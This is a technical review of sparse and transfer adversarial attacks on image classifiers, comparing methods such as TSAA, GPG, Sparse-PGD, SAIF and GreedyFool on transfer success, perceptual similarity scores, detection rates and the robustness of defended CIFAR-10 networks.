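TSAA, GPG and EGS-TSSA all transferred better than PGD0 when only the average share of changed pixels counted, but they all do worse when each perturbation must stay within 10% of the pixels. More than 60% of the perturbations from TSAA and GPG exceeded the limit and counted as failures, even if they fooled the victim model.

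The recount puts the generators at a disadvantage because they were trained to meet an average density rather than a maximum. TSAA and GPG also averaged above 10%. At a limit of 12%, GPG and PGD0 perform almost equally. A tester could also trim an oversized perturbation, for example by dropping the pixels with the lowest mask values, and check whether it still fools the victim. Some perturbations that now count as failures would probably pass.

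With feedback, TSAA beats both gradient attacks at all three limits. GPG leads unprojected Sparse-PGD by only 0.14 points at 10%, which is too small to mean much when the gradient attacks ran on only 5,000 images. Even with feedback, both generators lose a large share of their successes under the strict limit, because feedback controls only the average density. Song and Jung suggest that future versions could use a high percentile of the per-image densities instead.

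Feedback could improve the strict scores simply by bringing more images under the limit. To separate this from better attacks on the same images, Song and Jung split the change in success into two parts. For a given image, let b be 1 if the perturbation is within the limit and s be 1 if it fools the victim, with subscripts F for feedback and B for the baseline. Then:

b_F·s_F − b_B·s_B = (b_F − b_B)(s_F + s_B)/2 + (s_F − s_B)(b_F + b_B)/2

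The first term on the right is the contribution from density, and the second is that from success. If both versions fool the victim but only the feedback version is within the limit, the whole gain counts towards density. If both are within the limit but only the feedback version fools the victim, the whole gain counts towards success. An image that changes in both ways counts half towards each.

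Density accounts for 3.79 points of TSAA's 9.31-point gain at the 10% limit, and success accounts for the other 5.52. For GPG, density accounts for 2.60 points and success for 3.19. On images where both versions of TSAA stayed within the limit, the version with feedback fooled the victim models 31.99% of the time, compared with 18.76% for the baseline. Feedback therefore produced better perturbations as well as smaller ones, at least compared with Song and Jung's own TSAA baseline.

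### Why the generator may choose better pixels

Song and Jung tracked GPG's training epoch by epoch, using a single random seed. With fixed weights, the density stayed between about 15% and 18% for most of the run. They then roughly doubled the weight for the last three epochs to lower the density. Average success over the ten victims fell from 24.65% to 19.93% in the first of those epochs and recovered only to 21.03% by the end.

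With feedback and momentum, the generator reached its lowest density much earlier. In epoch 6 it changed only 4.2% of the pixels and succeeded 17.07% of the time. The weight then fell, which let the generator add pixels again. By epoch 11 it had reached 27.08% success at 9.9% density, while the baseline had 23.22% at 15.3%.

Both versions replaced a large share of their pixels in every epoch. To check whether they were discarding useful ones, Song and Jung switched the pixels dropped since the previous epoch back on and compared this with switching on the same number of random unused pixels. In the middle of training, restoring the dropped pixels raised the baseline's success by an average of 5.9 points more than adding random ones. The difference was about 3.5 points for the feedback versions near the target density. The generator therefore seems to discard more useful pixels under a fixed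 weight.

This fits their explanation, but the two versions also followed different schedules. The baseline had only three epochs to adapt to its final weight, while the feedback version had been near or below the target for much longer. A fixed weight that brought the density down to 10% early in training might have produced part of the gain, but Song and Jung didn't include such a baseline.

By contrast, feedback barely changed the results of EGS-TSSA. Its region mask depends only on the clean image and the surrogate, so lowering the sparsity weight can't add new locations. Song and Jung switched recently dropped pixels back on and tested the perturbations with and without the region mask. Without the mask, the feedback version succeeded 25.36% of the time and the baseline 22.44%. With the mask, the rates were 16.74% and 17.19%, respectively, so feedback had improved the perturbations only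 in places the mask excludes.

### A weaker rerun of TSAA

The size of TSAA's gain depends on the baseline. Song and Jung's rerun of TSAA had a 28.71% success rate on DenseNet-161 at 10.86% density, much lower than the 51.18% at 10.52% density that He and colleagues originally reported. Both tests used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a limit of 10 colour levels. The table compares results for the three victim models that both papers tested, and includes the original EGS-TSSA figures from Ming and colleagues.

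| Attack | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0, original test | 11.38% | 21.42% | 20.74% | 17.8% |
| PGD0, rerun | 10.09% | 20.94% | 23.54% | 18.2% |
| TSAA, original test | 9.20% | 39.48% | 51.18% | 33.3% |
| TSAA, rerun | 13.47% | 39.45% | 28.71% | 27.2% |
| TSAA with feedback | 11.92% | 38.60% | 59.13% | 36.6% |
| EGS-TSSA, original test | 14.78% | 57.66% | 44.86% | 39.1% |
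| EGS-TSSA, rerun | 17.75% | 44.63% | 32.16% | 31.5% |

Feedback raises TSAA's average on these victims by 9.3 points over the rerun's, but by only 3.3 over the originally reported average. On DenseNet-161, the gain drops from 30 points to 8 when measured against the original result. He et al. didn't test Wide ResNet-50, where feedback helped TSAA most, so that gain can't be checked against an original figure.

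The choice of test images probably doesn't explain the gap. He et al. used 5,000 images that the networks mostly labelled correctly, while Song and Jung used the whole validation set. If the original images had been much easier to attack, the gradient attacks should have done much better on them too, but the two papers' results for PGD0 and GreedyFool differ by at most 3.4 points on any of the three victim networks. Ordinary classification errors can't have added much to the original figure, since GreedyFool at its default settings scored only 1.42% on DenseNet-161.

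The same check makes differences in the networks' pretrained weights an unlikely cause, since they would probably have changed the gradient attacks' results too. That leaves the generator's training. Song and Jung used TSAA's official architecture and losses but followed the training schedule from the GPG paper, with three epochs at a sparsity weight of zero, nine at 0.00015 and three at 0.0002. He and colleagues say only that they tuned the loss weights for each density. Chance may also play a part, and neither paper reports how much the results vary between training runs.

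Ming and colleagues list the same TSAA results as the original paper, to the second decimal place, so they probably copied them instead of training TSAA again. If so, the 51.18% comes from only one measurement. But Ming and colleagues' own attack, EGS-TSSA, also did worse in Song and Jung's rerun, by about 13 points on both VGG-16 and DenseNet-161. In its original test, EGS-TSSA had a higher average on the three victim models than TSAA with feedback, and a slightly higher average than GPG with feedback, at 38.1%. Song and Jung's finding that TSAA with feedback beats EGS-TSSA therefore depends on the lower EGS-TSSA scores from their rerun.

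Feedback probably still helps, since GPG improved as well and TSAA with feedback beat even the original TSAA on average. How much it helps is less certain, because all the results come from one surrogate, one dataset and one target density. A much lower target might need a different rule. With a target of 0.5%, close to the density at which TSAA transferred well with the full colour range, a generator that changed half the pixels would have an error of 99, compared with 4 for a target of 10%. The first correction would be about 25 times as large and could easily empty the mask.

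### Sparse-PGD's own transfer test

Zhong and Liu describe Sparse-PGD's transfer success as high, which seems to conflict with its average of 20.27% in Song and Jung's test. Zhong and Liu's experiment used two undefended CIFAR-10 networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, with a limit of 20 pixels and no extra limit on colour changes. They compared Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS by running each attack on one network and testing the resulting images on the other.

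| Attack | VGG11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 to VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 28.4% | 37.4% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 43.9% | 48.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 40.0% | 56.7% |

Sparse-PGD clearly transfers better than Sparse-RS here, but the comparison doesn't include PGD0 or a trained generator. Song and Jung found that the unprojected version had only a small advantage over PGD0, and that the projected version did worse, at 14.46% against 18.78% on the convolutional victims.

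The much higher success rates on CIFAR-10 probably come largely from the larger colour changes. Twenty pixels are about 2% of a CIFAR-10 image, but each of their 60 colour values can move across the whole range, so the perturbation can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 7.7. In Song and Jung's test, about 5,000 pixels could change by at most 10 levels, which gives an ℓ2 norm of up to 4.8 on an image with 49 times as many colour values. Relative to the size of the image, the CIFAR-10 perturbation can be up to 11 times as large. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, and Zhong and Liu tested just one pair of networks.

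Their success rates may also include images that the victim model already mislabelled. Elsewhere in the paper they define attack success as 100% minus robust accuracy, and their ResNet-18 mislabels 6.1% of clean images. If the transfer test uses the same definition, the 43.9% success rate on ResNet-18 means that the attack succeeded on about 40% of the images the model had labelled correctly.

The results on matching networks are harder to explain. When the source and the victim were both ResNet-18, the two versions of Sparse-PGD succeeded on only 50.8% and 52.7% of images. In the paper's main test, both fooled an undefended ResNet-18 on every image with the same pixel limit. The transfer test used different step sizes, and it may also have used shorter runs or a separately trained copy of each network as the victim. If the victims were separate copies, the matching pairs also tested transfer,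 and Sparse-PGD failed on nearly half of the images even when the source and the victim had the same design.

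## How visible the perturbations are: colour limits, image similarity and detection

Researchers who call a perturbation stealthy or imperceptible may mean that people don't notice it, that the altered picture scores high on a formula for similarity to the original, or that a program built to spot adversarial examples doesn't flag it. A perturbation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Dong and colleagues describe SparseFool's full-range changes as obvious to a person, yet one detector missed about a quarter of them. The same detector caught 99.4% of I-FGSM images in which no colour value had changed by more than one level out of 255, which is almost certainly too little to see.

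### Two similarity scores

The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over both images and compares the brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. For one position of the window, the score is:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + a)(2σ₁₂ + b) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + a)(σ₁² + σ₂² + b)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the means of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, and σ₁₂ their covariance. The constants a and b, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1, keep the result stable in dark or flat areas. The final score is the average over all positions, and identical images score 1.

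Suppose an attack moves each value in a window up or down by 8 levels in a random-looking pattern that leaves the mean unchanged. The window's similarity score falls to about 0.48 if the window was flat, but only to about 0.99 if it had a strong texture, with a standard deviation of 0.2. People also see noise more easily in a clear sky than in grass.

However, averaging can hide a conspicuous local change. With an 11×11 window, a single pixel of a 224×224 image falls inside at most 121 of the 45,796 window positions. Even if the score dropped to zero in all 121, the average would fall by less than 0.003.

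LPIPS, a learned measure, passes both images through a trained network and compares the features at several layers. It weights the differences to match people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. A score of 0 means no difference, and higher scores mean less similarity. Because LPIPS relies on a neural network, a perturbation designed to disturb networks may raise the score more than its visibility to people warrants.

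### Why a few changed pixels stand out

PGD with a limit of 8 levels can increase the colour difference between two neighbouring pixels by at most 16 levels. A sparse attack with no colour limit can put a white pixel on a black coat. Croce and Hein note that pixels changed this way usually have a completely different colour from their surroundings. In one of their examples, the attack changed only 0.04% of the pixels (about 20), and the specks are clearly visible.

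A uniform colour limit only partly hides the perturbations. Croce and Hein also tried limits of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet pictures, or about 26 and 13 levels on the 0–255 scale. Some changes were still visible, especially on plain backgrounds.

### Limiting each pixel by its surroundings

Croce and Hein therefore set a separate limit for each pixel, based on how much the colour already varies around it. For each colour channel, they take the standard deviation across the pixel and its two horizontal neighbours, σₕ, and across the pixel and its two vertical neighbours, σᵥ. The limit depends on the smaller of the two:

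σ = √min(σₕ, σᵥ)

x′ = (1 + λσ) · x, with −κ ≤ λ ≤ κ

Here x is the original value, x′ is the new one and κ sets the overall strength. The three channels of a pixel share the same λ, so the pixel mostly becomes lighter or darker and keeps roughly the same hue.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 0.5, its horizontal neighbours are 0.3 and 0.7, and its vertical neighbours are 0.4 and 0.6. The smaller standard deviation is about 0.08, so σ is about 0.29. With κ = 0.4, the setting for CIFAR-10, the value can move by about 0.057, or 15 levels. If both vertical neighbours were also 0.5, σᵥ would be zero and the pixel couldn't change at all. This happens along a straight vertical edge, where a stray pixel would break the line.

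The attack needs to change more pixels when its colour changes are smaller. The table gives the share of pixels changed in four pictures that Croce and Hein use as illustrations. These are single examples, so they show only roughly how many more pixels the attack needs.

| Picture | Any colour | Uniform limit | Local limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, first | 0.2% | 1.2% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, second | 0.098% | 0.59% | 3.3% |
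| Restricted ImageNet, first | 0.05% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet, second | 0.05% | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The local limits also make the attacks fail more often. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, CornerSearch reduced robust accuracy to 2.2% when it could change 10 pixels to any colour, but only to 52.4% when it could change 100 pixels within the local limits. Under the same two conditions, PGD0 reduced it to 7.0% and 27.6%. With the local limits, PGD0 is the stronger attack, but it always changes all 100 pixels. CornerSearch usually changes only a few, so its changes are harder to spot.

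Dong and colleagues measured how much the local limits reduced attack success at equal pixel counts on an ImageNet Inception v3. With 100 pixels, PGD0's success fell from 78.8% to 48.1%. For targeted attacks with 4,000 pixels, success fell from 93.1% to 25.5%.

### GreedyFool's distortion map

The local limits depend only on a pixel's immediate neighbours, so they don't account for what the picture shows. For GreedyFool, Dong and colleagues instead trained a network, the generator, to predict where a change would be noticeable. It gives every pixel a distortion value ϱ between 0 and 1. During training, they added random noise of up to 8 levels to the picture, scaled at each pixel by 1 − ϱ, and trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the noisy picture from a real one.

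The generator is trained to fool the discriminator, so it learns to give high values of ϱ to pixels where noise would be obvious. It could also fool the discriminator by setting ϱ to 1 everywhere, which would remove all the noise. A small penalty on the sum of ϱ prevents this.

During the attack, GreedyFool multiplies each pixel's gradient by a weight before choosing which pixels to add to the perturbation. The weight is 1 for the quarter of pixels with the lowest values in the distortion map, 0 for the 30% with the highest, and falls linearly in between. The map therefore affects only where the changes go, while the size of each change depends on the separate colour limit.

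With a limit of 10 levels, the map raised the median number of changed pixels by 38%, from 161 to 222.5. It also lowered the accuracy of a network trained to detect the altered images from 75.4% to 67.9% (guessing would give 50%). GreedyFool still fooled Inception v3 on every image. The map clearly makes the changes harder for a network to detect, but it is less certain that people find them harder to see, because one network evaluated the noise during training and another evaluated the results.

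### SAIF's joint limits

Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, limit the number of changes and their size together. Like Sparse-PGD, SAIF multiplies an array of colour changes p by a mask s:

maximise L(x + s ⊙ p, y), with ‖s‖₁ ≤ k and ‖p‖∞ ≤ ε

SAIF uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which needs no projection. At each step, it finds the allowed p and s that would raise the loss most if the current gradient held everywhere. For p, this means setting every entry to ε or −ε, whichever would raise the loss. For s, it means setting the mask to 1 at the k entries that would raise the loss most and 0 elsewhere. The attack then moves part of the way from its current values towards these. Both sets of allowed values are convex, so the new values are also allowed.

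The mask can hold fractions, so limiting its sum doesn't strictly limit the number of changed entries. Imtiaz and colleagues therefore report success by the actual number of entries changed. As with σ-zero, these are colour-channel entries, not pixels. The table gives untargeted success against an Inception v3 ImageNet classifier.

| Entries changed | Full colour range | 100 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
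| 20 | 60.2% | 28.9% | – |
| 50 | 90.1% | 60.3% | – |
| 100 | 100% | 90.0% | – |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | – | – | 89.0% |
| 3,000 | – | – | 100% |

To fool the network on every image, SAIF had to change about 30 times as many entries with a colour limit of 10 levels as with the full colour range. Even 3,000 entries are only 1.1% of the image. AutoAttack also succeeded on every image at each of these colour limits, but it changed about 98% of the entries.

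Imtiaz and colleagues judged visibility by eye. They found SAIF's changes slightly noticeable in smooth areas, such as a beige couch, and negligible elsewhere. When they removed the limit on the number of changes, the attack changed every pixel, and they could see the changes even at 10 levels.

Imtiaz and colleagues' claim that SAIF beats other sparse attacks by a wide margin needs more caution. In their test, PGD0 fooled Inception v3 on only 7.8% of images when it could change 200 entries across the full colour range. Dong and colleagues got 61.1% from PGD0 with 50 pixels, which is at most 150 entries. Imtiaz and colleagues also list PGD0 as a black-box attack, although it uses gradients, so they may not have run it in its usual form.

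### SSIM scores for sparse attacks

Williams's attack, SA-MOO, includes the size of the changes in its search. It sets each channel of a selected pixel to an extreme value or leaves it unchanged. When two candidates both fool the model, it keeps the one with the smaller ℓ2 size. The table gives results on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, for which Williams also adapted Sparse-RS to prefer smaller changes.

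| Attack | Success | Mean pixels changed | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MOO | 97.6% | 131 | 0.99 |
| Sparse-RS, adapted | 96.9% | 134 | 0.98 |
| Homotopy attack | 86.4% | 906 | 0.94 |
| SAPF | 92.7% | 4,734 | 0.86 |
| GreedyFool | 41.2% | 1,721 | 0.99 |

SAPF, a factorised attack and forerunner of TSAA, has the lowest score because its changes reach many more windows. GreedyFool changes more than ten times as many pixels as SA-MOO but gets the same score, because each change is small.

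High similarity scores don't guarantee that the changes are hard to see. Williams shows an ImageNet picture that Sparse-RS visibly distorts, although its SSIM is 0.96. The paper's ℓ2 figures are also hard to use. The average for SA-MOO on this network is 38.9, but changing 131 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 can give a length of at most about 20, so the figures may be squared lengths.

### More transfer, lower similarity

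Dense transfer attacks have a different visibility problem, because they often need a larger colour limit to fool an unseen model. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports how image similarity falls as this limit rises, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a DenseNet-121 as the victim.

| Attack | Colour limit | Success | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
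| "Traditional" baseline | 4/255 | 5.23% | 0.863 |
| "Traditional" baseline | 8/255 | 15.35% | 0.788 |
| "Traditional" baseline | 16/255 | 43.38% | 0.603 |
| Pei and colleagues' attack | None given | 100% | 0.781 |

The paper doesn't name the baseline attack behind these figures, so they can't be attributed to PGD or any other particular attack. It also doesn't give the number of images used. The task is unusual too, because the images come from a deepfake detection competition and an attack succeeds when the detector labels a computer-generated picture as real.

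The new attack, which won the competition, converts the picture into the internal code of a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It alters that code, rather than the pixels, to fool the surrogate, then turns the result back into a picture. It uses MI-FGSM for the gradient updates. At about the same SSIM, it succeeded on every image, compared with 15% for the baseline with a limit of 8/255. Pei and colleagues say its changes fall mainly on the foreground subject.

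### Pulling back the largest changes

Pei and colleagues had to build a different kind of attack to raise similarity. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, keep an existing transfer attack and change only how it turns its chosen direction into a step. They blame much of the visible speckle on entries that reach the colour limit, so they add a penalty on the largest change:

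minimise −L(x + δ, y) + λ‖δ‖∞, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The method, called ST, handles this penalty through a second array v, which acts as a correction to each step. This is the "dual" part of the name, and the perturbation δ is the "primal" part. With the default settings, the two updates are:

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + αuₜ − αvₜ )

vₜ₊₁ = P( vₜ + β(2δₜ₊₁ − δₜ) )

Here uₜ is the direction from the original attack, such as MI-FGSM's momentum, and Π is the usual projection. The correction builds up at entries where the perturbation is large. P then limits the sum of the correction's absolute values to λ by shrinking every entry towards zero by the same amount. For example, if the correction is (5, 3, 1) and λ is 4, P subtracts 2 from each entry, stopping at zero, and returns (3, 1, 0). The next step then pulls back the first entry of the perturbation the most and applies no correction to the third.

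The penalty is meant to reduce the largest change, but that change usually still ends up at the limit, ε. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty instead improves the image by leaving fewer entries at ε.

The test of ST used 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, a ResNet-50 surrogate and a limit of 16/255. In the table below, MS-SSIM is SSIM measured at several image sizes. NIQE uses only the altered picture and measures how far its statistics depart from those of natural photographs. Lower is better for LPIPS and NIQE, and higher is better for MS-SSIM.

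| Attack | Success | LPIPS | MS-SSIM | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 31.98% | 0.155 | 0.953 | 8.29 |
| PGD with ST | 32.31% | 0.128 | 0.966 | 6.69 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.86% | 0.289 | 0.923 | 13.08 |
| MI-FGSM with ST | 44.19% | 0.198 | 0.953 | 10.36 |
| DIM | 57.05% | 0.296 | 0.912 | 10.34 |
| DIM with ST | 57.20% | 0.220 | 0.941 | 8.97 |
| OPS | 96.10% | 0.293 | 0.879 | 6.75 |
| OPS with ST | 95.66% | 0.257 | 0.897 | 5.76 |

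The success rates are averages over seven victim models and the surrogate. If PGD fooled the surrogate every time, its average on the seven victims was about 22%, close to I-FGSM's 19.6% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. ST improved all three similarity and quality scores in the table for every attack and barely changed the success rates. Dai and colleagues chose λ separately for each attack, which may somewhat favour the modified versions.

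The ℓ∞ penalty may not account for the whole gain. The original MI-FGSM had an LPIPS of 0.289, where lower is better. The two-part update reduced this to 0.258 with a penalty on the ℓ2 size and to 0.198 with the ℓ∞ penalty.

A smaller colour limit would also make the images cleaner, so Dai and colleagues ran the attacks at limits from 2/255 to 32/255. At equal success rates, MI-FGSM with ST scored better than plain MI-FGSM, and most results for four other attacks followed the same pattern, so the cleaner images are not due only to a weaker attack.

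In the same runs, with a colour limit of 16/255, PGD has much better LPIPS and MS-SSIM scores than OPS, a stronger transfer attack, but it rarely fools the victim models. The stronger attacks can match PGD's 32% success rate with a much smaller colour limit, and Dai and colleagues found that they then scored better than PGD. The apparent trade-off between transfer and visibility therefore comes largely from giving every attack the same limit, although a larger limit still makes any one attack's changes more visible.

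Even at 16/255, whether PGD or OPS scores better depends on the metric. OPS scores better on NIQE, a measure of how natural an image looks (6.75 against 8.29, where lower is better), while PGD scores better on LPIPS and MS-SSIM. Dai and colleagues suggest studies with human viewers as the next step.

Williams's SSIM scores don't show whether sparse perturbations are less visible than PGD's, even when combined with the results from Pei and colleagues and Dai and colleagues. Williams didn't test any dense attacks, and the other two studies didn't compare their dense attacks with sparse ones. The three studies also used different images, and none measured what viewers noticed.

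### Two detectors on dense and sparse attacks

Dense and sparse attacks can be compared more directly on detection, because Dong and colleagues tested both on the same Inception v3 network. Their dense attacks included I-FGSM but not PGD. One of their two detectors, SRM, uses statistics developed to find messages hidden in images. The other is the trained network they also used to test the distortion map.

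| Attack | Colour limit, levels | Pixels changed | SRM detection rate | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 80,372 | 99.4% | 86.2% |
| I-FGSM | 4 | 87,870 | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| PGD0 | 255 | 200 | 87.8% | 99.9% |
| PGD0 with local limits | 255 | 1,000 | 79.0% | 94.9% |
| SparseFool | 255 | 81 | 74.4% | 97.7% |
| SparseFool | 10 | 642 | 73.6% | 86.8% |
| GreedyFool | 255 | 27 | 61.5% | 94.0% |
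| GreedyFool | 10 | 222.5 | 54.0% | 67.9% |
| GreedyFool | 2.5 | 1,121 | 57.2% | 50.0% |

SRM detected I-FGSM much more reliably than it detected the sparse attacks, as expected, since it was designed to detect hidden messages, which also make small changes to many pixels. The trained network, however, detected PGD0's changes to 200 pixels, which could take any value, slightly more reliably than I-FGSM's changes of up to 4 levels. A defender who relied on SRM would therefore miss many sparse perturbations that the trained network could detect.

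The colour limit matters as much as the number of pixels changed. When Dong and colleagues lowered GreedyFool's limit from 255 levels to 2.5, the trained network's accuracy fell from 94% to chance, but the attack changed about 40 times as many pixels. SRM's detection rate fell at first and then rose slightly as the perturbation spread. Dong and colleagues list no false-alarm rate for SRM beside these figures, so it's hard to judge how useful a detection rate of 54% would be in practice.

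## What the attacks reveal about defended models

Researchers usually compare defended models in a table that lists each model's accuracy on clean images beside its robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced the best-known of these, a leaderboard of models evaluated with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls this leaderboard the most widely used standard benchmark for robustness. AutoAttack is usually more reliable than a single PGD run because it needs no tuning for each model and, as Zhong and Liu note, includes both white-box and black-box attacks.

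Sparse and transfer attacks can add useful information to a table of AutoAttack results. AutoAttack usually limits the ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 size of a perturbation, so an attack that limits the number of changed pixels tests a different kind of perturbation. A sparse attack that only queries the model can also find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Transfer attacks estimate how often someone with no access to the model could fool it, which is usually less often than AutoAttack can.

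### Fifteen networks at 20 pixels

Zhong and Liu attacked 15 CIFAR-10 networks, changing at most 20 pixels per image. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Every network except the undefended one is named after its training method. DM, for example, trains on extra images from a diffusion model. Sparse-AutoAttack combines the attacks in the three columns before it.

| Network | Trained against | Clean | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
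|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 93.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GD | ℓ∞ | 87.4 | 25.2 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| PORT | ℓ∞ | 84.6 | 21.4 | 9.1 | 14.6 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| DKL | ℓ∞ | 92.2 | 29.3 | 9.9 | 15.8 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| DM | ℓ∞ | 92.4 | 26.9 | 9.9 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| HAT | ℓ2 | 90.6 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| PORT | ℓ2 | 89.8 | 17.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10.5 | 4.9 |
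| DM | ℓ2 | 95.2 | 31.8 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| FDA | ℓ2 | 91.8 | 25.5 | 15.8 | 19.2 | 18.8 | 14.1 |
| ℓ1-APGD | ℓ1 | 80.7 | 39.8 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| Fast-EG-ℓ1 | ℓ1 | 76.2 | 37.1 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 24.6 | 16.8 |
| PGD0-A | 20 pixels | 77.5 | 56.0 | 9.9 | 21.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| PGD0-T | 20 pixels | 90.0 | 61.1 | 27.3 | 37.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| sAT | Pixels | 84.5 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 75.3 | 36.2 | 36.2 |
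| sTRADES | Pixels | 89.8 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

The DM network trained against ℓ∞ attacks labels 92.4% of clean images correctly but only 5.9% under Sparse-AutoAttack. The same training method does much better against the ℓ∞ attacks it was designed for. On CIFAR-10, DM's ℓ∞ robust accuracy is probably around two thirds, since *Robust Principles* (2023) reports 66.33% for a larger network trained on similar generated images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 72.58% clean accuracy and 38.83% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. In Zhong and Liu's tests, what appears to be the same CIFAR-100 network was only 8.0% accurate when the attacks could change 10 pixels.

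This gap is expected. ℓ∞ training changes each colour value by at most 8 levels, while a sparse attack can change one by up to 255, so the network never trains on the changes that a sparse attack makes. A lower pixel limit would have raised the 8.0% figure, so comparing it with 38.83% doesn't show that the network is five times as weak against sparse attacks.

The ranking of defended models doesn't always stay the same between the ℓ∞ limit and the pixel limit. On CIFAR-100, a small FDA network trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 11.6% accuracy at 10 pixels, more than DM's 8.0%. A wider FDA network scored 32.06% under AutoAttack, below DM's 38.83%, and the small one would probably score lower still. DM therefore seems to lead under the ℓ∞ limit and trail under the pixel limit, though the difference in network size makes this less certain.

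Even the choice of pixel limit can change which model ranks higher. The two PORT networks in the table have the same architecture, but one was trained against ℓ∞ attacks and the other against ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2 network was ahead by 30.6% to 25.0% at 10 pixels and by 13.8% to 13.0% at 15, but behind by 4.9% to 6.7% at 20. A table with only the 20-pixel column would make ℓ∞ training look like the better choice for PORT.

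Among the networks not trained on sparse attacks, the two trained against ℓ1 attacks did best against 20-pixel attacks. Zhong and Liu suggest this is because ℓ1 attacks tend to produce fairly sparse perturbations. These two networks also have much lower clean accuracy, at 76.2% and 80.7%, compared with 95.2% for the DM network, which was trained against ℓ2 attacks. Dividing by clean accuracy makes their advantage larger, since ℓ1-APGD stayed correct on 21% of the images it had labelled correctly before the attack, and DM on 11%. But someone who expects few attacks may prefer DM for its higher clean accuracy.

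### A model that resists only its own training attack

PGD0-A and PGD0-T were both trained on images generated with PGD0. The A stands for ordinary adversarial training, and the T for TRADES, a variant that also penalises the network for giving different predictions on the clean and altered versions of an image.

PGD0-T kept 61.1% accuracy under PGD0 but only 4.5% under Sparse-AutoAttack. Testing with PGD0 alone would have made it look very robust, since it scored 21 points higher than the best network trained against ℓ1 attacks. Under Sparse-AutoAttack with 20-pixel perturbations, the two networks trained with PGD0 had the lowest robust accuracy of all 14 defended networks, below every network trained against dense attacks, although their own training had used 20-pixel perturbations.

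The high score under PGD0 is partly circular as evidence of robustness, because training changed the network until PGD0 often failed. PGD0 rarely swaps a pixel once it has selected it, so the network may have learned to withstand changes only to the pixels PGD0 tends to choose.

A stronger gradient attack would not have corrected the ranking. Projected Sparse-PGD reduced PGD0-T only to 27.3%, still well above the roughly 18% of the ℓ1 networks. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 4.9%.

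Dense attacks can be misleading in the same way. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) lists several evaluations of a defence called Feature Scatter, whose robust accuracy was 60.60% in the most favourable one, 36.62% under AutoAttack and 36.31% under the paper's own attack. For another defence, AWP, the corresponding figures all fell between 28.78% and 30.70%. AWP was tested on harder images, so the accuracy levels aren't comparable, but the difference in spread shows that a tester with only a moderately strong attack would have estimated AWP's robustness about right and greatly overestimated Feature Scatter's.

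### Training with Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu used Sparse-PGD to train sAT with ordinary adversarial training and sTRADES with TRADES. They ran a 20-iteration attack on each training batch. Sparse-RS would have been too slow, and training with 20 Sparse-RS queries gave almost no robustness.

The training version of Sparse-PGD has three changes, each tested on sTRADES. One is to choose at random, for every batch, between the projected and unprojected gradients. This gave a robust accuracy of 61.7% under Sparse-AutoAttack, compared with 41.5% when training always used the projected gradient, 39.4% when it always used the unprojected one, and 51.5% when it switched between them every five epochs. A network may adapt more easily to one predictable attack without becoming robust in general, which would also fit PGD0-T's results.

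Another change was to wait longer before restarting the mask, since a 20-iteration attack leaves few iterations to recover from a restart. Increasing the wait from 3 to 10 iterations improved robust accuracy from 51.7% to 61.7%.

The third was to allow more pixels in training than in testing. Robust accuracy at 20 pixels was 34.0% after training with a limit of 20, 61.7% with a limit of 120, and 55.5% with a limit of 200. This complicates the comparison with PGD0-T, which was trained with the settings from Croce and Hein's original work. When both methods trained with a limit of 20 pixels, robust accuracy was 34.0% for Sparse-PGD training and 4.5% for PGD0-T. Nearly half of the 57-point gap in the table therefore appeared only with the larger training limit, and Zhong and Liu didn't report whether PGD0 training would benefit from a larger limit too.

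The sTRADES network's robustness carries over only partly to other sparse perturbations. The network kept 61.7% accuracy against 20 scattered pixels, but only 46.7% against two 3×3 patches, which cover at most 18 pixels, and 26.7% against one 5×5 patch. Networks trained against those patches kept 72.3% and 55.9%, respectively.

### Gradient masking or a weak attack

sAT had 75.9% and 75.3% accuracy against the two versions of Sparse-PGD, but 36.2% against Sparse-RS. At least 39% of the test images therefore had an adversarial version within the limit that each version of the gradient attack missed, even with full access to the network. A tester who relied on either version would have reported more than twice the network's actual accuracy under attack.

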